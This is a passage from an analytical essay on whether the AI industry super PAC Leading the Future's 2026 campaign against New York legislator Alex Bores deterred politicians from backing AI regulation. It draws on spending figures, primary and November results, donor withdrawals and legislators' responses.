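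The network had also left him alone while someone else led the effort to pass the bill. The bills he sponsors after taking office on 3 January 2027 will be better evidence than his speech.

The day after the primary, Dean Ball wrote on X that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future, which had opposed Bores, "should have put its weight behind" him, according to Politico. Ball had been a top AI adviser in the Trump White House and was about to become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. His reason was that Lasher, unlike Bores, supported a data centre moratorium and could do more harm to the industry's priorities. OpenAI declined to comment on Leading the Future.

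Ball's argument is strong if the industry most needs computing power. Bores would have let developers build faster if they met his energy conditions, while a moratorium would stop new construction. The argument is weaker on rules for AI models, where Bores wanted a national law stricter than the RAISE Act and knew how to write one.

Backing Bores would also have ruined the warning to other legislators, who would have seen the industry reward the sponsor of one of the country's strictest AI bills. Ball's advice makes more sense for a network that wants friendly votes in Congress than for one that wants to deter other politicians from sponsoring AI bills.

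### How each side read the result in June

Leading the Future made little use of its victory, although Molly White had told Michigan Public before the vote that whichever side won would do so. The group did not mention Bores in its election-night statement and would not say whether it thought the result reflected public opinion on AI or whether it would enter other competitive races.

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, publicly claimed credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) quotes its statement: "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." A group has good reason to claim credit for a defeat if it wants other politicians to learn from it. Leading the Future, by contrast, may have stayed quiet partly because it had decided that attacking people was bad for its reputation.

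Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby. He said the previous six months had shown how much money the movement could raise, and that he would welcome "another fight like Bores". He also said pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI employees had been pressing the company to do the same, so his groups were at most partly responsible.

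Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians "don't seem particularly afraid of". He gave the money that poured in to support Bores as the main reason.

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thought advocates of regulation were making excuses for an embarrassing loss. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico.

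Kovacevich had a point. Carson's network had spent heavily to put Bores in Congress, and Bores had warned that losing would scare other politicians, so it was convenient for his allies to conclude afterwards that the defeat had reassured people. They also needed politicians to believe it, because legislators who feel safe are more likely to sponsor bills. But unlike Carson's claim of a "strategic victory", Calvin's claim can be checked against later events. If he was right, the network that opposed Bores should have found it hard to make new threats, and politicians should have kept supporting AI safety rules.

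### No second target

Leading the Future did not run another campaign like the one against Bores. Within days of the primary, a person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another. Citation Needed's tally, which includes the November elections, shows no significant spending by the group against anyone else.

The network could have afforded more attacks. Its main committee ended June with $31.5 million, after giving $20 million to its affiliates during the quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Its spokesman said the money would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Two days after the primary, it announced it would spend $600,000 to support Jay Feely, a Republican in a competitive House primary in Arizona.

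The network still had politicians to target, so the lack of attacks does not show that it had deterred every politician from supporting AI regulation. Carson had publicly invited another fight in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, a Democratic state legislator, was running for Congress on a platform of AI regulation. Leading the Future did not mount a campaign against him, and he unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in November.

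State legislators, who write most AI bills, mainly saw the network support candidates rather than attack them. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that by August the network had endorsed 18 candidates for state legislatures in eight states, all Republicans. It also pledged $5 million to support Representative Byron Donalds for governor of Florida and spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won his party's nomination for governor. A legislator could still fear being targeted as Bores was, but by the end of 2026 the network had gone a year without naming another target.

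### A high win rate in the primaries

By 9 July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in the primaries, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face the voters, according to CNBC. The one who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, on whom it had spent $1.4 million. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) called the Illinois primaries an early setback for both the AI and crypto industries, though crypto groups suffered the larger losses there. They spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination.

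Many of these candidates were likely to win anyway, which makes the record less impressive than it looks. In *What the first AI elections tell us*, Irwin wrote early in the year that Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own", while Public First spent money where it might make a difference.

White's figures for Fairshake show how much backing favourites can inflate a win rate. The crypto network's spokesman cited a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. By White's count, the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

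Supporting likely winners can earn their gratitude, which may be useful to the network once they are in Congress, but such support does much less to frighten opponents.

### Caution in the general election

Both AI networks cut their spending sharply after the primaries, from $50.7 million on those races to $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. He suggested that their part in the midterms might turn out to be the story of one New York primary that "forced the industry to step away from the limelight".

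Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the general election spending. About 31 percent of that, or $2.3 million, went to competitive races, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). All $2.3 million supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican from South Carolina. The network reported $34 million in cash at the time, so it chose not to spend more.

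Observers attributed this to public hostility. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, which had spent money supporting Bores, commissioned the poll, and people don't always vote the way they tell pollsters they will.

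Unpopularity is probably only part of the explanation. Public First supported the more popular side, yet had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. Any network that wants allies in both parties has a reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress. Sledge also pointed out that a few allies in safe seats can be enough, because blocking a bill takes fewer members than passing one.

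Leading the Future withdrew only partly. In mid-October it began advertising through a new super PAC, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. By the end it had spent about $10 million on the general election, still mostly on safe seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### The November results

Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Counts of the AI money spent on Graham range from $4.1 million (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) to $5.2 million (Citation Needed's tracker). In North Carolina, the Republican Laurie Buckhout lost to Representative Don Davis. Guardrails Alliance had spent $612,000 against Buckhout, and the network had spent $509,000 supporting her in her primary.

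These defeats are poor evidence of how voters judged AI policy. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network had supported lost their close races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cited. They included Rhett Marques of Alabama, who had received $960,000 in support from Public First in his primary. Democrats won competitive Senate races in states as different as Maine and Texas, and Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's involvement.

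The results still matter for deterrence, because politicians will consider whether a super PAC's side wins when deciding how much to fear it. The network's largest investment of the autumn failed. Sherrod Brown's 2024 defeat, which Fairshake had celebrated, was the best-known example of the method the network copied, but Brown then won an Ohio Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to oppose him and support his opponent. White concluded that lawmakers now had "a lot less reason" to be scared of Fairshake. They may reason the same way about its imitators.

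### The donors

The clearest change in behavior after the primary came from one of the network's own donors. Stan (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, the unpaid half of the pledge he and his wife had made. He called the matter "so much of a distraction". Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, wrote that the decision followed intense backlash. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal messages and attributed the decision to pressure from the company's employees.

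OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A Public First spokesperson told Sledge that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its "biggest backers are walking away". That was an exaggeration, since Brockman is the only one of the largest donors on record as withdrawing.

The network finished the elections with just over $20 million left. That would pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, not counting new donations or whatever its nonprofit holds. Legislators have less to fear than they did when the network was announcing ever larger totals, but they can't assume the threat is gone.

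### Politicians who pressed on

The best example of defiance is Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah. The White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill he had introduced. He instead made the money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" an issue in his state Senate campaign, Axios reported. He won on the day Bores lost, and said he would continue to work on AI policy.

Fiefia had known about the attack on Bores for months and went ahead anyway, as a Republican in a state where Leading the Future was endorsing legislative candidates. But the pressure on him came mainly from the White House, so his case is better evidence of his willingness to resist pressure in general than of this super PAC's influence. The two primaries were on the same day, so he also made his choices without knowing the result of Bores's race.

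Illinois legislators approved a frontier AI bill with mandatory outside audits in the spring of 2026, while Think Big was still attacking Bores. This is some evidence against even a narrow form of deterrence, in which legislators keep regulating AI but avoid strict provisions. But the Illinois sponsors were in a safer position than Bores had been, because OpenAI had endorsed their bill.

Byron Donalds moved towards regulation even though Leading the Future had promised $5 million to support him, so he evidently did not think he had to avoid the subject. He announced federal legislation on data centres and signalled support for an AI "bill of rights" that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had failed to pass. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

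During the general election campaign, Sledge saw candidates trying to appear more favourable to AI safety and regulation than their opponents. They would probably have avoided the subject if the attack on Bores had made it politically risky. But not every industry-friendly candidate lost. In Utah's Republican primary, Representative Blake Moore declined to oppose a huge proposed data centre and beat a challenger who had made the project a central issue.

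Support for regulation may have grown for reasons unrelated to the network. Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them as people worried about powerful new models. Politico noted that the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models since November 2025, and that OpenAI had begun to support stronger state measures. Some politicians who continued to push for regulation therefore took less risk than Bores had a year earlier.

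### Politicians who may have held back

Examples of legislators who backed down are much harder to find, but they would be even if many had. The closest thing to direct testimony is Vermont legislator Monique Priestley's remark that she and her colleagues in other states were nervous, which doesn't show that any of them dropped a bill.

Governor Hochul moved to weaken the RAISE Act a few weeks after the network named Bores, the bill's sponsor, as a target. The timing is consistent with deterrence, but the network had threatened Bores rather than her, and direct lobbying and the existing California text she could use explain her decision at least as well.

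Other companies' spending makes it even harder to tell why state legislators stayed silent on AI. Super PACs with funding from Meta were ready to spend $65 million on state races, Jenkins reported, and Meta and Google together created a $10 million group to support candidates for the California legislature. A California legislator who decided against an AI bill might have been thinking of those groups rather than the campaign against Bores.

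Public First wants legislators to believe it will protect them. Carson told NOTUS that candidates should not have to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they raise AI policy. Its $13 million for Bores made that promise more believable, but an ordinary state legislator can't count on that much support. No other candidate received close to that much from its super PACs, and in July Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, an average of $1.25 million each.

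The campaign is unlikely to have deterred politicians from supporting AI regulation in general, since many in both parties embraced it while the network still had enough money to attack them. It may have led a few legislators to choose a milder bill or leave the sponsorship to somebody else. Kovacevich also described the network's intended message narrowly, telling Rogelberg that it would target people who led a push for regulation without the industry's input. That description doesn't quite fit Bores, who had shown drafts of his bill to the leading developers.

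### Bores since the primary

Bores still speaks about AI policy, but he no longer emphasises the chilling effect he had predicted if he lost. He now presents the race as a success for the issue. In August he told Jenkins that the race had shown a supposedly "minor or latent issue" to be "actually at the forefront". He said AI differs from crypto because it affects nearly everyone and motivates both donors and voters. In October he told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

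Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, will leave the Assembly when his two-year term ends on 31 December 2026, the day before the law takes effect. He had put his Assembly career at risk by entering the race for Congress, a month before Leading the Future named him as a target. Other legislators may still see his departure as a consequence of leading on AI regulation, but a state legislator who sponsors a similar bill and runs for re-election in a safe district would be taking a smaller risk.
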